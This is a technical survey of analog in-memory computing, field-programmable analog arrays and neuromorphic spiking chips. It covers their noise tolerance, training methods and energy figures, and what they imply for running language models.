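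The method requires no retraining and adds less than 1% to the number of operations. With it, the smaller language model Phi-3-mini reached 78.4% in the simulated conditions for which IBM had trained its analog version, compared with 79.7% for IBM's version and 72.9% for the unmodified model. The method does less well on very small models. Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion weights, reached 42.8% under the same conditions, compared with 45.5% for IBM's version.

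### Small adapters beside fixed weights

Engineers can also leave the analog weights alone and train a small addition to correct them. The usual form is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which changes a layer's output from $Wx$ to

$$Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

where $W$ is the fixed matrix, $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices of rank $r$, and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs and a rank of 8, the adapter has 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many as the layer itself.

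An adapter that runs on a digital processor is exact and easy to replace, and switching tasks doesn't require reprogramming the analog cells. But the processor has to keep up with the analog arrays. Li and colleagues avoid this requirement by putting the adapter on analog arrays too, though that exposes it to the same noise as the rest of the model.

They also send the eight largest input channels through a protected path whose converters make no errors. Such a path is easy to assume in a simulation but would take extra resources on a real chip.

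### Why attention is harder

All these methods rely on programming the weights once and using them many times. In attention, however, the model computes a new query, key and value for each token in every layer. It compares the query with all earlier keys to calculate how much each earlier token matters, then adds up the corresponding values in those proportions. The stored keys and values are called the KV cache.

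To do these multiplications in a crossbar, the chip would have to write new keys and values for every token. Llama-3-8B stores 1,024 numbers for the key and 1,024 for the value in each of its 32 layers, so the chip would write 65,536 numbers per token. HERMES needs up to 30 attempts to program a cell accurately.

Wear can also be a problem. At 50 tokens per second, an array with room for 8,000 tokens would rewrite each row every 160 seconds. Flash cells that survive 100,000 writes would last about six months in continuous use. Phase-change and resistive cells can last longer, but an engineer has no time to measure and correct errors in data the chip has just written.

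Most designs therefore leave attention to digital circuits. *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the cache entries for the first 8 and most recent 120 tokens in digital memory and writing the rest to analog arrays in batches.

The first token matters because attention weights must add up to 1, and models tend to put the unused weight on that token when no earlier token is relevant. An error there therefore affects everything that follows. Recent tokens matter because they carry the immediate context. For Qwen3-8B, protecting both groups gave a perplexity of 10.67, almost the same as the error-free 10.64. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.) Protecting 128 random tokens gave 12.61.

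The noise model comes from measurements on hundreds of chips, and the noise gets four times worse between 25 and 100°C. At 100°C, Qwen3-8B solved 42.7% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark with an unprotected analog cache, and 80.2% with the protected one. The protection would add an estimated 3% to the energy used for generating text, but nobody has built the chip.

### Models that can revise their text

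The earlier study by Feng, Ye and colleagues uses a diffusion language model instead of an ordinary one. An ordinary language model makes each token final as soon as it produces it. A diffusion model starts with masked text and fills it in over many rounds, beginning with the tokens it is most confident about, so it can leave uncertain tokens until there is more context.

They tested whether this explains the better tolerance to noise. In a diffusion model with 45 million weights, forcing the choice of a token at the start changed 84% of later tokens, compared with 27% when the choice was forced eight rounds later. Drawing new noise in every round gave no consistent advantage, so averaging doesn't explain the result.

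The extra rounds take time and energy. Hardware errors cut the diffusion model LLaDA-8B's score on GSM8K by 40% with 64 rounds and by 4% with 512, but the 512 rounds used nearly eight times as much energy.

### How large the experiments are

The recent studies use different tests and noise models, so their results show how well each remedy works in its own setting but not how the remedies compare.

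| Work | Model | Errors | Test | Without errors | With errors | With remedy | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | 20% random error in each stored bit | WikiText-103, perplexity | – | 2,330 after ordinary noise-aware training | 941 | Simulation |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, attention projections in 6 of 32 layers | 7-bit DACs, 2% input noise, 100 conductance steps | Question answering, F1 (word overlap) | 48.5, with perfect converters | 31.5 | 43.9 | Simulation |
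| Karfakis and Gupta | Phi-4, 14 billion weights | Resistive memory after one day, 6-bit ADCs | Average of four multiple-choice tests | 74.4% | 27.0% | 72.2% | Simulation |
| Feng and colleagues, on the KV cache | Qwen3-32B | Noise level 0.10, fitted to chips | WikiText-2, perplexity | 6.87 | 11.20 | 7.38 | Simulation |
| Feng and colleagues, on diffusion | Llama-3-8B | Noise level 0.15, fitted to chips | GSM8K | 74.8% | 51.2% | – | 16 flash chips plus digital circuits |
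| Feng and colleagues, on diffusion | LLaDA-8B, 256 rounds | Noise level 0.15, fitted to chips | GSM8K | 70.2% | – | 62.8% | 16 flash chips plus digital circuits |

The two models with 8 billion weights are the largest in these experiments to use physical analog chips, but neither ran entirely on them. The flash arrays multiplied by the fixed weights, and digital hardware did the rest. The procedure also includes a noise model fitted to the chips, and Feng and colleagues caution that their deployment diagram doesn't show a complete model running on the chips. Karfakis and Gupta also cite a 2025 demonstration of ALBERT, a much smaller language model, on a 14-nanometre analog chip.

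The chips in the flash experiment were too noisy for either large model. Feng and colleagues provisionally set the acceptable loss at 2%. By that standard, Llama-3-8B tolerates a noise level of up to 0.03 and LLaDA-8B up to 0.09, but the noise level in the experiment was 0.15.

Qwen3-32B is the largest model simulated, but the errors mainly affect its stored attention state. Phi-4 is the largest with errors in the fixed weights throughout the network. Its score of 72.2% is encouraging, but it comes from multiple-choice tests, where the model doesn't write a long answer in which an early mistake could lead to others. The drop for Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, where the model has to write out its reasoning, is probably a better guide to ordinary use. None of these tests measures whether noise changes a model's safety behaviour.

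Within a single study, larger models generally stayed closer to their normal scores. Karfakis and Gupta brought Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 within 4 percentage points of their normal scores using 6- and 8-bit ADCs, while models with one or two billion weights remained further below theirs. It is unknown whether this trend continues up to hundreds of billions of weights.

### Why training is harder than inference

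To train a network, an analog chip has to update its weights with electrical pulses whose effect depends on the state of the cell. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Analog In-memory Training on General Non-ideal Resistive Elements*, describe the change as

$$w' = w + \Delta w\,F(w) - |\Delta w|\,G(w)$$

where $\Delta w$ is the change that the training algorithm asks for, $F$ is the cell's average response to upward and downward pulses, and $G$ is half the difference between its downward and upward responses. In an ideal cell, $F$ is 1 and $G$ is 0.

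Suppose a weight can lie between −1 and 1 and is now 0.5. In a simple model of a real cell, an upward pulse raises it by half a step, and a downward pulse lowers it by one and a half steps. Ten pulses in each direction therefore lower the weight by about ten steps instead of cancelling.

This happens even when the network has already found the best weights. The training algorithm still calculates small changes from each batch of examples. These average to zero, but upward and downward pulses change a weight by different amounts, so the weight drifts towards the point where the two amounts are equal. This acts as a hidden penalty on weights far from that point, and noisier training examples make the penalty stronger.

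Training also needs much finer steps than inference. If a cell has 100 steps between −1 and 1, each step is 0.02, and an update of 0.0005 is too small to write. Li and colleagues store such updates in digital memory until they add up to a full step. Without that memory, the score of Llama-3-8B with perfect converters fell from about 48 to 35.5. The lower score was exactly the same with two different training algorithms, which suggests that almost no updates reached the cells. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States* that matching digital training usually requires 8 bits or more. HERMES manages between 3 and 4.

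### Residual Learning

Wu and colleagues at Cornell University, IBM and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute presented their Residual Learning method at NeurIPS 2025. It adds a second array, $P$, to the main array $W$, and the network computes with $W + \gamma P$, where $\gamma$ is a fixed factor. The training algorithm adjusts $P$ to correct the remaining error in $W$, moves part of that correction into $W$, and repeats.

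As $W$ improves, less is left to correct, so $P$ approaches zero. The engineers set up the second array so that upward and downward pulses have equal effects at zero, which removes the bias there. The updates to $W$ also shrink towards zero, so the unequal pulses stop moving $W$.

This setup has to be accurate. An older two-array method called Tiki-Taka relied on a similar idea, and in one simulation a modest shift in the balance point made it perform worse than training with a single array. The extended version of Residual Learning uses a digital buffer to filter out read noise and writes a correction only once it is large enough.

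The published tests are simulations. With an early version of the paper, the group reported results for ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights. They fine-tuned it on small images rather than training it from scratch. On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, it reached 96.3% accuracy with two arrays, compared with 96.6% for digital training and 94.4% for plain analog training. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the two-array method recovered much less of the lost accuracy, reaching 80.8% compared with 84.0% for digital and 79.9% for plain analog.

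Tianyi Chen of Cornell, who led the work, told Infobae that analog in-memory computing could reduce energy use by up to 1,000 times. This figure describes the hardware's potential, since these simulations measured accuracy rather than energy use. He also said the group planned to adapt the method to open-source models. He, Li and Wu partly did this in a later paper, but they trained only adapters, which contain a small fraction of a language model's weights.

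Training on physical chips has been much smaller in scale. *Transfer Learning on Edge Using 14nm CMOS Compatible ReRAM Array* describes training on resistive memory with several versions of Tiki-Taka. The physical test used compressed images of handwritten digits, and the researchers ran the vision transformer experiment only in simulation.

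## Field-programmable analog arrays

The crossbars described so far multiply by a matrix, and other circuits handle the rest of the network. A field-programmable analog array (FPAA) is more general, because its user can wire amplifiers, capacitors and transistors into a new circuit after the chip leaves the factory. Its digital counterpart, the field-programmable gate array (FPGA), has been on sale since the 1980s and is now common. The trade magazine New Electronics dates the first proposals for FPAAs to the late 1980s, but they remain a niche product. Much of the research on large FPAAs comes from Jennifer Hasler's group at Georgia Tech.

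### Switches that also multiply

An FPGA consists of small logic blocks and a network of wires between them. A logic block is typically a few lookup tables, which store the output for each combination of inputs. Switches along the wires determine which blocks are connected, and each switch is either open or closed.

Hasler compares the usual layout to Manhattan, with blocks as buildings and wires as streets. At each intersection, a signal can go straight or turn. Her group's FPAA uses this layout, with 98 analog blocks and 98 logic blocks sharing the wires and a small microprocessor beside them. An analog block contains transistors, capacitors, amplifiers and a few more complicated parts. The group made the chip on a 350-nanometre process, which is several decades old.

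The main difference is in the switches. Each one is a single transistor with a floating gate, which holds charge as a flash cell does. If the charge puts the gate well above the chip's 2.5-volt supply, the transistor passes less than a trillionth of an ampere and acts as an open switch. If it puts the gate well below zero, the transistor acts as a closed switch. In between, the transistor passes a limited current set by the stored charge.

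A partly open switch can therefore store a weight and multiply by it. In Mathews and Hasler (2024), in *Hopfield vs Ising*, the current is approximately

$$I = I_0\,W\,e^{\Delta V/U_T}$$

where $I_0$ is a reference current, $W$ is the weight set by the stored charge, $\Delta V$ is the change in the input voltage, and $U_T$ is about 25 millivolts at room temperature. Raising the input by 17 millivolts doubles the current, and so does changing the weight from 1 to 2. Where several such transistors meet on one wire, their currents add up, as in any crossbar. The routing network can thus multiply a vector by a matrix with the same transistors that it uses to connect blocks.

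Floating gates also save a lot of space. Earlier FPAAs stored their settings as bits and needed something like a DAC for each adjustable value. Hasler estimates that a square millimetre at 350 nanometres has room for either 220 six-bit DACs or 16,000 floating-gate values. The whole chip has about 600,000 programmable elements.

### From a drawing to a working circuit

The designer draws a diagram on a computer, with blocks for functions such as "filter" or "classifier". Georgia Tech's free software translates the diagram into a list of parts and connections. A second program, adapted from one for FPGAs, assigns each part to a place on the chip and finds a path for each wire. The result is a switch list, which gives the setting for every floating gate the circuit uses.

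The computer sends this list to the chip's microprocessor over a USB cable. The processor programs the gates, using pulses of about 12 volts to pull electrons off a gate and about 6 volts to push them on. A 14-bit ADC on the chip measures the results. After programming, the processor loads its normal software and the circuit starts running. The group also built a remote version, in which a user emails the design to a server with an FPAA attached and gets the measurements by email.

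The new circuit still needs calibration, partly because the programming system measures a different transistor from the one that later does the multiplying, and the two are meant to be identical but differ slightly. Mathews and Hasler report that calibration reduced the typical mismatch across 816 transistors from 26.5 millivolts to 1.6. Since 17 millivolts can double a current, the uncorrected error would make precise weights useless. After calibration, a typical error changes a current by roughly 7%, though some transistors will be further off. Each chip needs its own calibration.

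### Recognising a spoken word

The group's best-known demonstration is a circuit that detects a command word. The microphone's voltage feeds directly into a bank of filters, each of which passes a narrow range of frequencies. After each filter, an amplitude detector tracks the sound's strength in that range, and another filter smooths the result over a short time. One analog block can hold all three stages for one frequency range. The output is a set of slowly changing voltages that represent the sound's spectrum.

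A single spectrum isn't enough to identify most words, because "dark" and a word with the same sounds in another order would have similar average spectra. A later version of the design, used as a test case in Hasler's *Analog Programmable Standard Cells and Synthesis*, therefore adds delays. With four frequency ranges and two delays for each, the classifier would receive 12 values, four current and eight from slightly earlier.

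The routing network multiplies these values by a matrix, which gives each candidate word a score in the form of a current. Suppose there are two values, 3 and 1, and two words. If the first word has weights of 2 and 1, it scores 7. If the second has weights of 1 and 3, it scores 6. A winner-take-all circuit then compares the currents and switches on only the output for the largest, so the first word wins. If the values change to 1 and 3, the scores become 5 and 10, and the second word wins. The output is a digital signal, so the circuit doesn't need an ADC for the scores.

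In the published test, the chip picked out the word "dark" in a phrase from TIMIT, a standard collection of recorded speech. The researchers had tuned the weights by hand. Hasler reports that the circuit drew less than 23 microwatts and used less than 1 microjoule per decision. At 23 microwatts, a coin cell that stores 0.6 watt-hours could run the circuit for about three years, not counting the microphone's power use.

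Hasler calls this a 1,000-fold improvement over similar digital neuromorphic systems, which she says need 1 millijoule or more per decision. For the digital figure, she cites another group's 2019 keyword-spotting benchmark. Her own chip dates from 2016, and the two systems never ran the same test. The factor of 1,000 therefore includes any difference in task difficulty as well as the energy the analog circuits saved. The 23 microwatts was measured and is more reliable than the comparison.

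### Two optimisers on one chip

Mathews and Hasler used the same FPAA to compare two kinds of circuit that solve optimisation problems by settling into a state of low energy. One of the problems was max-cut, in which the points of a network must be divided into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Suppose each link adds 1 to the energy if its ends are in the same group and subtracts 1 if they aren't. A triangle then has an energy of 3 with all its points in one group, and −1 with two in one group and one in the other. The circuit settles into the second arrangement because its energy is lower.

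In a Hopfield network, each point is an amplifier whose high or low voltage shows which group the point belongs to. In this Ising network, each point is an oscillator, and oscillators in different groups swing in opposite directions. Both networks found the best answer in every trial. The Hopfield network took about 100 microseconds on average and drew 0.02 microwatts, while the Ising network took 425 microseconds and drew 1 microwatt. Multiplying these averages gives about 2 picojoules for the Hopfield network and 425 for the Ising network, excluding the buffers and external signals.

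The networks had only three or four points, and there are only eight ways to divide four points, so a person could solve these problems on paper. The experiment is more useful as a comparison, because the oscillators and Hopfield neurons used the same transistors on the same chip. Studies of such circuits usually differ in their manufacturing process as well as their design. On the FPAA, the oscillators needed manual tuning for every problem, and each one filled a whole analog block, which had room for four Hopfield neurons.

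### Later designs

Kumar, Nandi and colleagues at the Indian Institute of Science and Washington University in St. Louis took a different approach to analog precision. Their chip, which Kumar, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *ARYABHAT*, describe, stores each weight as 8 ordinary bits and turns it into a current just before use. It also replaces multiplication with additions and a curved function $h$. Apart from a constant factor,

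$$w x \approx g(w+x) - g(w-x)$$

where $g(u)$ stands for $h(2C+u) + h(2C-u)$, and $C$ is a constant that the designer chooses. To see why this works, let $h$ be the square of its input. The difference is then exactly $8wx$, and the circuit only has to scale the result. The real circuit builds its curve from a few straight pieces, and more pieces make it more accurate. Because this method doesn't depend on one particular range of currents, a user can run the same circuit slowly at low power or quickly at higher power.

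The 180-nanometre prototype ran a small network that computes XOR (whether exactly one of two inputs is on), a simple classifier, and a bank of 30 filters for recognising everyday sounds. It recognised the sounds about as accurately as the software version, but the chip could process only six filters at a time, so the whole bank took five passes, and a separate computer added up the results.

Chen and Savidis (2025) of Drexel University built a 65-nanometre FPAA with 12 analog blocks on 4 square millimetres, described in *Synthesis of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits on a Programmable Array*. Users can place individual transistors as well as ready-made parts. Chen and Savidis used it to make amplifiers, a comparator and two kinds of analog-to-digital converter. The better converter reached an effective resolution of 6.8 bits, and the other reached 3.7 bits, or about 13 levels. These are general-purpose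 circuits, and they did not run a neural network on the array.

Hasler's newer tools can also turn a Python description into the layout of a custom chip. Her example is a small sound classifier at 65 nanometres with four filters, delays, a matrix multiplication and a winner-take-all circuit. Her group has made libraries of standard analog parts on processes from 350 down to 16 nanometres. A designer could try out a circuit on an FPAA and then use much of the same description to order a fixed chip without the FPAA's unused blocks and switches.

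### Networks fixed at manufacture

POLYN Technology builds fixed chips directly. Its software generates an analog circuit from a digitally trained neural network. *POLYN Technology Announces First Silicon-Implemented NASP Chip* (Oliver, 2025) describes the first such chip, which detects whether someone is speaking. The company says the chip uses about 34 microwatts and responds in 50 microseconds, without a clock or converters.

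Those two figures multiply to 1.7 nanojoules per decision, nearly 600 times less than the FPAA's microjoule. But the POLYN chip draws more power, and detecting speech is easier than recognising a word. Most of the apparent gain comes from counting a decision every 50 microseconds, far more often than a device listening for a voice needs.

A fixed design can omit connections that its network doesn't use. Clarke, in *Polyn adds NeuroVoice AI software to NASP chip*, reports POLYN's claim that this saves power compared with some in-memory chips, which connect every node to all its neighbours. But each new task needs a new chip. Oliver (2026), in *POLYN Technology Announces Tapeout of Automotive Chip*, describes how POLYN generated another layout, with its own weight matrices, for a sensor that estimates a tyre's grip on the road.

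The company sent that design to the factory by April 2026 and had engineering chips for customers to evaluate by late September. POLYN Technology's *POLYN Delivers First VibroSense TMS Engineering Sensor Nodes for Customer Evaluation* (2026) reports a third-party test in which a car braking from 40 kilometres per hour on wet basalt stopped in 55.5 metres with the sensors and 63.2 metres without them. The commercial version won't go to the factory until mid-2027. On an FPAA, by contrast, changing the weights requires only a new download.

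The manufacturer of a fixed chip also can't correct its weights one by one after measuring them. POLYN says its voice chip closely matched the model in testing. Its chief executive, Aleksandr Timofeev, acknowledged in *POLYN Technology and ALTER TECHNOLOGY France Collaborate on Joint Chip Validation Lab* (Cox, 2026) that "new approaches are needed" to check that analog networks work correctly and tolerate faults.

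### Could an FPAA hold a language model?

The Georgia Tech chip has 600,000 programmable elements. If each signed weight takes two floating gates, as in a crossbar, the chip could hold at most 300,000 weights. In practice it would hold fewer, because many elements have to connect parts or set amplifier currents. ARYABHAT can hold a network with eight hidden layers of 156 units each and 256 outputs, which has about 210,000 weights, not counting those in the input layer. The table compares both chips with the crossbar chips described earlier, for a language model with 7 billion weights.

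| Chip | Weights per chip | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| ARYABHAT, 180 nm | About 210,000 | 33,000 |
| Georgia Tech FPAA, 350 nm | At most 300,000 | 23,000 |
| HERMES, 14 nm | 4.2 million | 1,700 |
| Georgia Tech design at 40 nm, projected | At most 30 million | 230 |
| TetraMem MLX300, 12 nm, planned | 64 million | 110 |

The projected row uses Hasler's expectation that moving from 350 to 40 nanometres would make the design 100 times denser. At that density, one chip might hold a very small language model.

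Connections would be a bigger problem than storage. In the Hopfield experiment, at most 13 lines could enter an analog block from outside, which limited a fully connected network to 16 neurons. A layer in a language model may add up 4,096 inputs for each output. With 13 inputs per block, each sum would need at least 316 blocks, and the chip has 98.

An FPAA also couldn't load the model's layers one after another, as a digital chip can, because rewriting the floating gates for every token would wear them out. It has no large memory for the keys and values that attention needs, either. An FPAA the size of today's devices therefore can't run a useful language model, and a cluster of thousands would use much of its energy moving signals between chips.

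### Where FPAAs are useful

FPAAs have run sound classifiers, processed signals from a knee joint for rehabilitation, and planned paths for robots. Hasler reported in 2019 that even the largest signal-processing designs used only about 12 of the chip's 98 analog blocks. Georgia Tech has used FPAAs in its courses since 2005 because a student with a laptop and one board can build and measure many different circuits.

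In all of these designs, though, the switches that provide flexibility take up space and add capacitance and resistance to the wires. According to *The Rise of SoC FPAA Devices* (Hasler, 2022), a configurable circuit with twice the area of a custom one also uses about twice the energy for the same operation. By Hasler's figures, FPGAs use 3 to 10 times the area and 30 to 100 times the energy of custom digital chips. She argues that an FPAA can avoid much of this overhead by computing in its switches, but that works best for matrix multiplication and similar operations.

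FPGAs succeeded anyway because they were easy to buy and use. Hasler says designers still choose FPGAs partly because there are few commercial FPAAs and few engineers with experience of them. The FPAAs on sale, from companies such as Anadigm and Okika, are much smaller than her group's chip. She notes that less than a dollar's worth of ordinary parts could replace Anadigm's. Andrea Riverso of the distributor Farnell told New Electronics that programmable analog parts mainly suit prototyping and research, and that a hardwired circuit is often cheaper once the requirements are settled.

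The most promising place for an FPAA is probably right behind a sensor, where the input is already analog and the output is a single decision. An FPAA makes much less sense as an accelerator for a digital computer, because signals would have to be converted in both directions, and Hasler writes that the conversions would remove nearly all the benefit.

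## Neuromorphic chips and spiking networks

Like FPAAs, neuromorphic chips tend to work best close to a sensor, though for a different reason. Most run spiking neural networks, whose units exchange spikes instead of numbers. When the input changes little, most units don't fire and the chip does little computation. The energy saved depends mainly on how often the units fire.

### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

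The usual unit is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It holds one number, its state, which is a stored value on a digital chip and typically the charge on a capacitor on an analog one. At each step the state loses a fixed share of its value and gains the new input:

$$u_t = \lambda v_{t-1} + x_t$$

Here $v_{t-1}$ is the neuron's state after the previous step, $\lambda$ is the leak factor, and $x_t$ is the weighted sum of the arriving spikes. If $u_t$ reaches the threshold, the neuron sends a spike and its state $v_t$ resets to zero. Otherwise $v_t = u_t$.

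With a leak factor of 0.9, a threshold of 1 and an input of 0.3 per step, the neuron's state rises from 0.3 to 0.57, 0.813 and then 1.03. The neuron fires on the fourth step and resets to zero. An input of 0.6 makes it fire every second step, while a steady input of 0.1 never makes it fire, because the leak keeps the state below 1. The neuron converts signal strength into a spike rate and filters out weak signals.

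It also has a short memory. After ten steps without input, its state falls to 35% of its earlier value, so recent inputs affect it more than old ones.

### Why energy follows activity

A spike is either present or absent, so the receiving neuron only has to add a weight to its state. If 1,000 neurons feed into one neuron and 20 of them fire, the chip reads 20 weights and does 20 additions, while an ordinary layer would do 1,000 multiply-accumulates.

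The same saving is available in any network with many zeros, whether or not it uses spikes. In *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the ideal case, in which having a share $\rho$ of the inputs equal to zero shrinks both the arithmetic and the memory traffic to $1-\rho$ of their former size. GPUs gain much less from zeros. Their threads run in lockstep, so a thread with nothing to do usually waits for the others. Their memory also works best when it delivers long continuous blocks, and skipping scattered zeros breaks up those blocks.

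A spiking chip can lose its energy saving for several reasons. One is that the network often needs many time steps to process one input, because a single spike carries very little information. If a neuron fires on 20% of 8 steps, the chip reads its outgoing weights 1.6 times on average, whereas an ordinary chip reads them once. *Large Language Models Inference Engines based on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) estimates that, in language models of the GPT-2 type, spiking attention uses 85% less energy than ordinary attention in the smallest model and 65% less in the largest, because larger models needed more time steps.

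Updating the neurons also takes energy. According to *IML-Spikeformer* (2025), one neuron update on Intel's Loihi chip uses about ten times as much energy as delivering one spike to one connection. In the example with 20 spikes, the spikes use 20 units of energy and the update uses 10. Cutting the spikes from 20 to 5 therefore only halves the total, from 30 to 15. *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron* (2026) keeps the number of spikes low by encoding each value in the timing of a single spike, but notes that other uses of energy can dominate on digital asynchronous chips.

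Finally, the chip has to send each spike to the right place. Identifying one neuron among a million takes 20 bits, so a one-bit spike travels as a message of at least 20 bits. If more than 5% of the neurons fire, sending a list with a 0 or 1 for every neuron would take fewer bits. Communication takes a lot of energy in the brain too. Katti and colleagues cite an estimate that the grey matter of the human cortex uses about 1.67 watts for communication and 0.05 watts for computation.

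### Three ways to train a spiking network

Conversion starts from an ordinary trained network and replaces each unit's output with spikes. For example, a neuron with no leak might subtract the threshold from its accumulated input after each spike instead of resetting to zero. With a threshold of 1 and an input of 0.3 per step, it fires on steps 4, 7 and 10, and these three spikes in ten steps represent 0.3.

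More precise values take longer to represent with spike counts, since counting to 255, the largest 8-bit number, can take 255 spikes. *SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) therefore also lets each step stand for a binary digit, so that 13, or 1101 in binary, needs three spikes instead of 13. Its neurons have no leak, and the threshold adapts so that few neurons stay silent or fire constantly. On a GPU, the model works with whole-number spike counts without producing individual spikes.

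Developers can also train the spiking network directly. Ordinary training asks how the error would change if a unit's output changed slightly, but a spike can't change slightly. The slope of its output is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. The remedy is a surrogate gradient, a smooth slope that stands in for the real one when the software calculates the weight updates. Liu (2026), in *SymbolicLight V1*, uses

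$$\frac{1}{1+4(u-\theta)^2}$$

where $\theta$ is the threshold. The slope is 1 at the threshold, 0.86 at a distance of 0.2 and 0.06 at a distance of 2, so training mostly adjusts neurons that were close to firing. The network still sends all-or-nothing spikes when it computes its output. A drawback is that each state depends on the one before it, so the software has to work through the steps in order, while GPUs are fastest when they can do many calculations at once.

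Local rules avoid this by using only information available at the connection itself. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a connection gets stronger if its input spike arrives shortly before the receiving neuron fires, and weaker if it arrives shortly after:

$$\Delta w = \begin{cases} A\,e^{-\Delta t/\tau} & \text{input first} \\ -A\,e^{-\Delta t/\tau} & \text{input second} \end{cases}$$

Here $\Delta t$ is the time between the two spikes. With $A = 0.01$ and $\tau = 20$ milliseconds, an input spike 10 milliseconds before the output spike raises the weight by 0.006, and one 10 milliseconds after lowers it by the same amount. The rule strengthens inputs that help predict the neuron's firing. But it doesn't use any information about whether the network's answer was right, so it suits adapting to a familiar sensor signal much better than learning to write text. Some versions add a reward signal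 that provides part of this information.

### Frozen weights and learning in use

With conversion and surrogate gradients, training normally happens on GPUs. The developer then loads the finished weights onto the neuromorphic chip, which can keep them frozen. Katti and colleagues explain that this common arrangement keeps the chip simple and lets developers use mature software. The neurons' states still change while the chip runs, much as a language model's stored conversation does, but a reset erases them, and the weights stay as the developer tested them.

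A chip that learns in use needs extra circuits to record recent spikes at each connection and rewrite the weights. Two such chips can start out identical and end up with different weights as they receive different inputs. A factory test then covers only the weights the chip had when it was tested, which makes later audits harder.

An engineer can still copy the model off a digital chip, such as Loihi 2, that learns in use. A safety argument about changing weights applies to a product only if learning is switched on after deployment, and a specification that lists "on-chip learning" shows only that the chip can learn.

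### The main systems

Intel's Loihi 2 is a digital chip with 120 cores, each of which can simulate up to 8,192 neurons. Its messages can carry numbers of up to 32 bits rather than only one-bit spikes. The largest machine built from it, Hala Point, has 1,152 chips and supports about 1 billion neurons and 128 billion connections.

SpiNNaker2, which grew out of work at Manchester and Dresden, is also digital but consists of many small programmable processors. BrainScaleS-2 has analog neurons that run much faster than biological ones, which makes it useful for neuroscience, but it isn't efficient at arithmetic. Katti and colleagues list 9.29 billion operations per second per watt for it, about 1/600 of the figure for Nvidia's H100, although the two chips' operations differ and BrainScaleS-2 is made with a much older process.

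China's largest neuromorphic system is Darwin Monkey, which Zhejiang University presented in August 2025. It combines 960 digital Darwin 3 chips and has more than 2 billion neurons. The neuron count can overstate how large a language model such a machine can hold, because the machine usually runs out of memory for weights before it runs out of neurons.

The German research organisation Fraunhofer built SENNA, a much smaller mixed-signal chip whose users can rewire its neurons, somewhat as on an FPAA. Pscheidl, Herzer and colleagues (2025) report in *SENNA* that the chip uses 0.687 picojoules per synaptic operation, the delivery of one spike through one connection. IBM's TrueNorth, a spiking chip from 2014, used 2.5 picojoules per operation (400 billion operations per second per watt). By the figures given earlier, an H100 uses about 1 picojoule for a multiply-accumulate, not counting the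 energy to fetch the numbers. SENNA's basic operation uses only slightly less energy than that, so its advantage has to come from keeping its weights close to where they are used and skipping silent neurons.

The chip responds to an incoming spike within 40 nanoseconds, and the delay is predictable. The Dutch company Innatera launched Pulsar, a mixed-signal chip for similar uses, in 2025. It combines analog and digital spiking circuits with a small ordinary processor, for sensors that must always stay on.

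| System | Type | Size | Learning on the chip | Tasks | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 | Digital | Up to 980,000 neurons per chip | Possible | Language model, audio and video processing | Members of Intel's research community |
| Hala Point | Digital | 1,152 Loihi 2 chips | Possible | Research on large networks | Sandia National Laboratories |
| SpiNNaker2 | Digital | 152 processors per chip | Possible | Brain simulation, robotics | Customers of SpiNNcloud |
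| BrainScaleS-2 | Mixed-signal | 512 neurons per chip | Possible | Neuroscience experiments | Researchers |
| Darwin Monkey | Digital | 960 chips, over 2 billion neurons | Possible | Brain simulation | Zhejiang University |
| SENNA | Mixed-signal | 1,024 neurons, 25,600 connections | None reported | Tests of speed and energy | Its developers |
| Pulsar | Mixed-signal | One small chip | Normally runs trained weights | Sensor signals | Makers of sensor devices |

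### What NeuroBench standardises

These chips are hard to compare because their developers have used different tasks and different units, such as synaptic operations per second, spikes per neuron or joules per answer. Many also tested a new algorithm on a new chip, so a reader can't tell which produced the gain. A group of universities and companies proposed NeuroBench in 2023 to fix these problems.

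Kashif and colleagues describe NeuroBench as a benchmark with shared tasks, measurements and test code. The tasks include classifying images, recognising gestures from event-based cameras, predicting signals over time, and control. The benchmark can test both spiking and converted networks on neuromorphic chips, GPUs or ordinary processors. Each result includes accuracy, delay, power, energy per input and resources used.

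A reader can then see whether a low energy figure came with lower accuracy. But Kashif and colleagues' list of tasks doesn't include writing text, so developers of spiking language models still choose their own comparisons.

### Language models on a neuromorphic chip

The best measurement so far is in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), where a model with 370 million weights ran on 24 Loihi 2 chips. Each weight in the model's main matrices is −1, 0 or 1 times a common factor, so the chip can add and subtract instead of multiplying. A fixed-size state replaces attention's growing store of keys and values, so the energy per token stays the same however long the text gets.

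The Loihi 2 system generated text at 41.5 tokens per second, using 405 millijoules per token. Qwen2.5-500M, a somewhat larger conventional model, generated about 13 to 15 tokens per second on Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small GPU board, using roughly 790 to 1,200 millijoules per token. Qwen used 16-bit weights, and compressing them to 4 bits would probably have narrowed the gap. Qwen was also more accurate, averaging 51.1% on six language tests. The Loihi 2 model averaged 39.6%, and a conventional model of the same size and training averaged 41.1%.

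The group first measured one layer on one chip and estimated that the whole model would use 59 millijoules per token. The real system used 405 millijoules, nearly seven times as much. It was 1.7 times slower than estimated, partly because of communication between chips, and drew about four times the expected power. Text generation runs only one layer at a time, and the other chips draw power while idle. Reading a prompt uses all the chips at once and takes only 3.7 millijoules per token. The 405 millijoules exclude the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back, which were not on the chips.

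With the output layer included, the model would need 31 chips. At that density, all of Hala Point could hold a model with about 14 billion weights.

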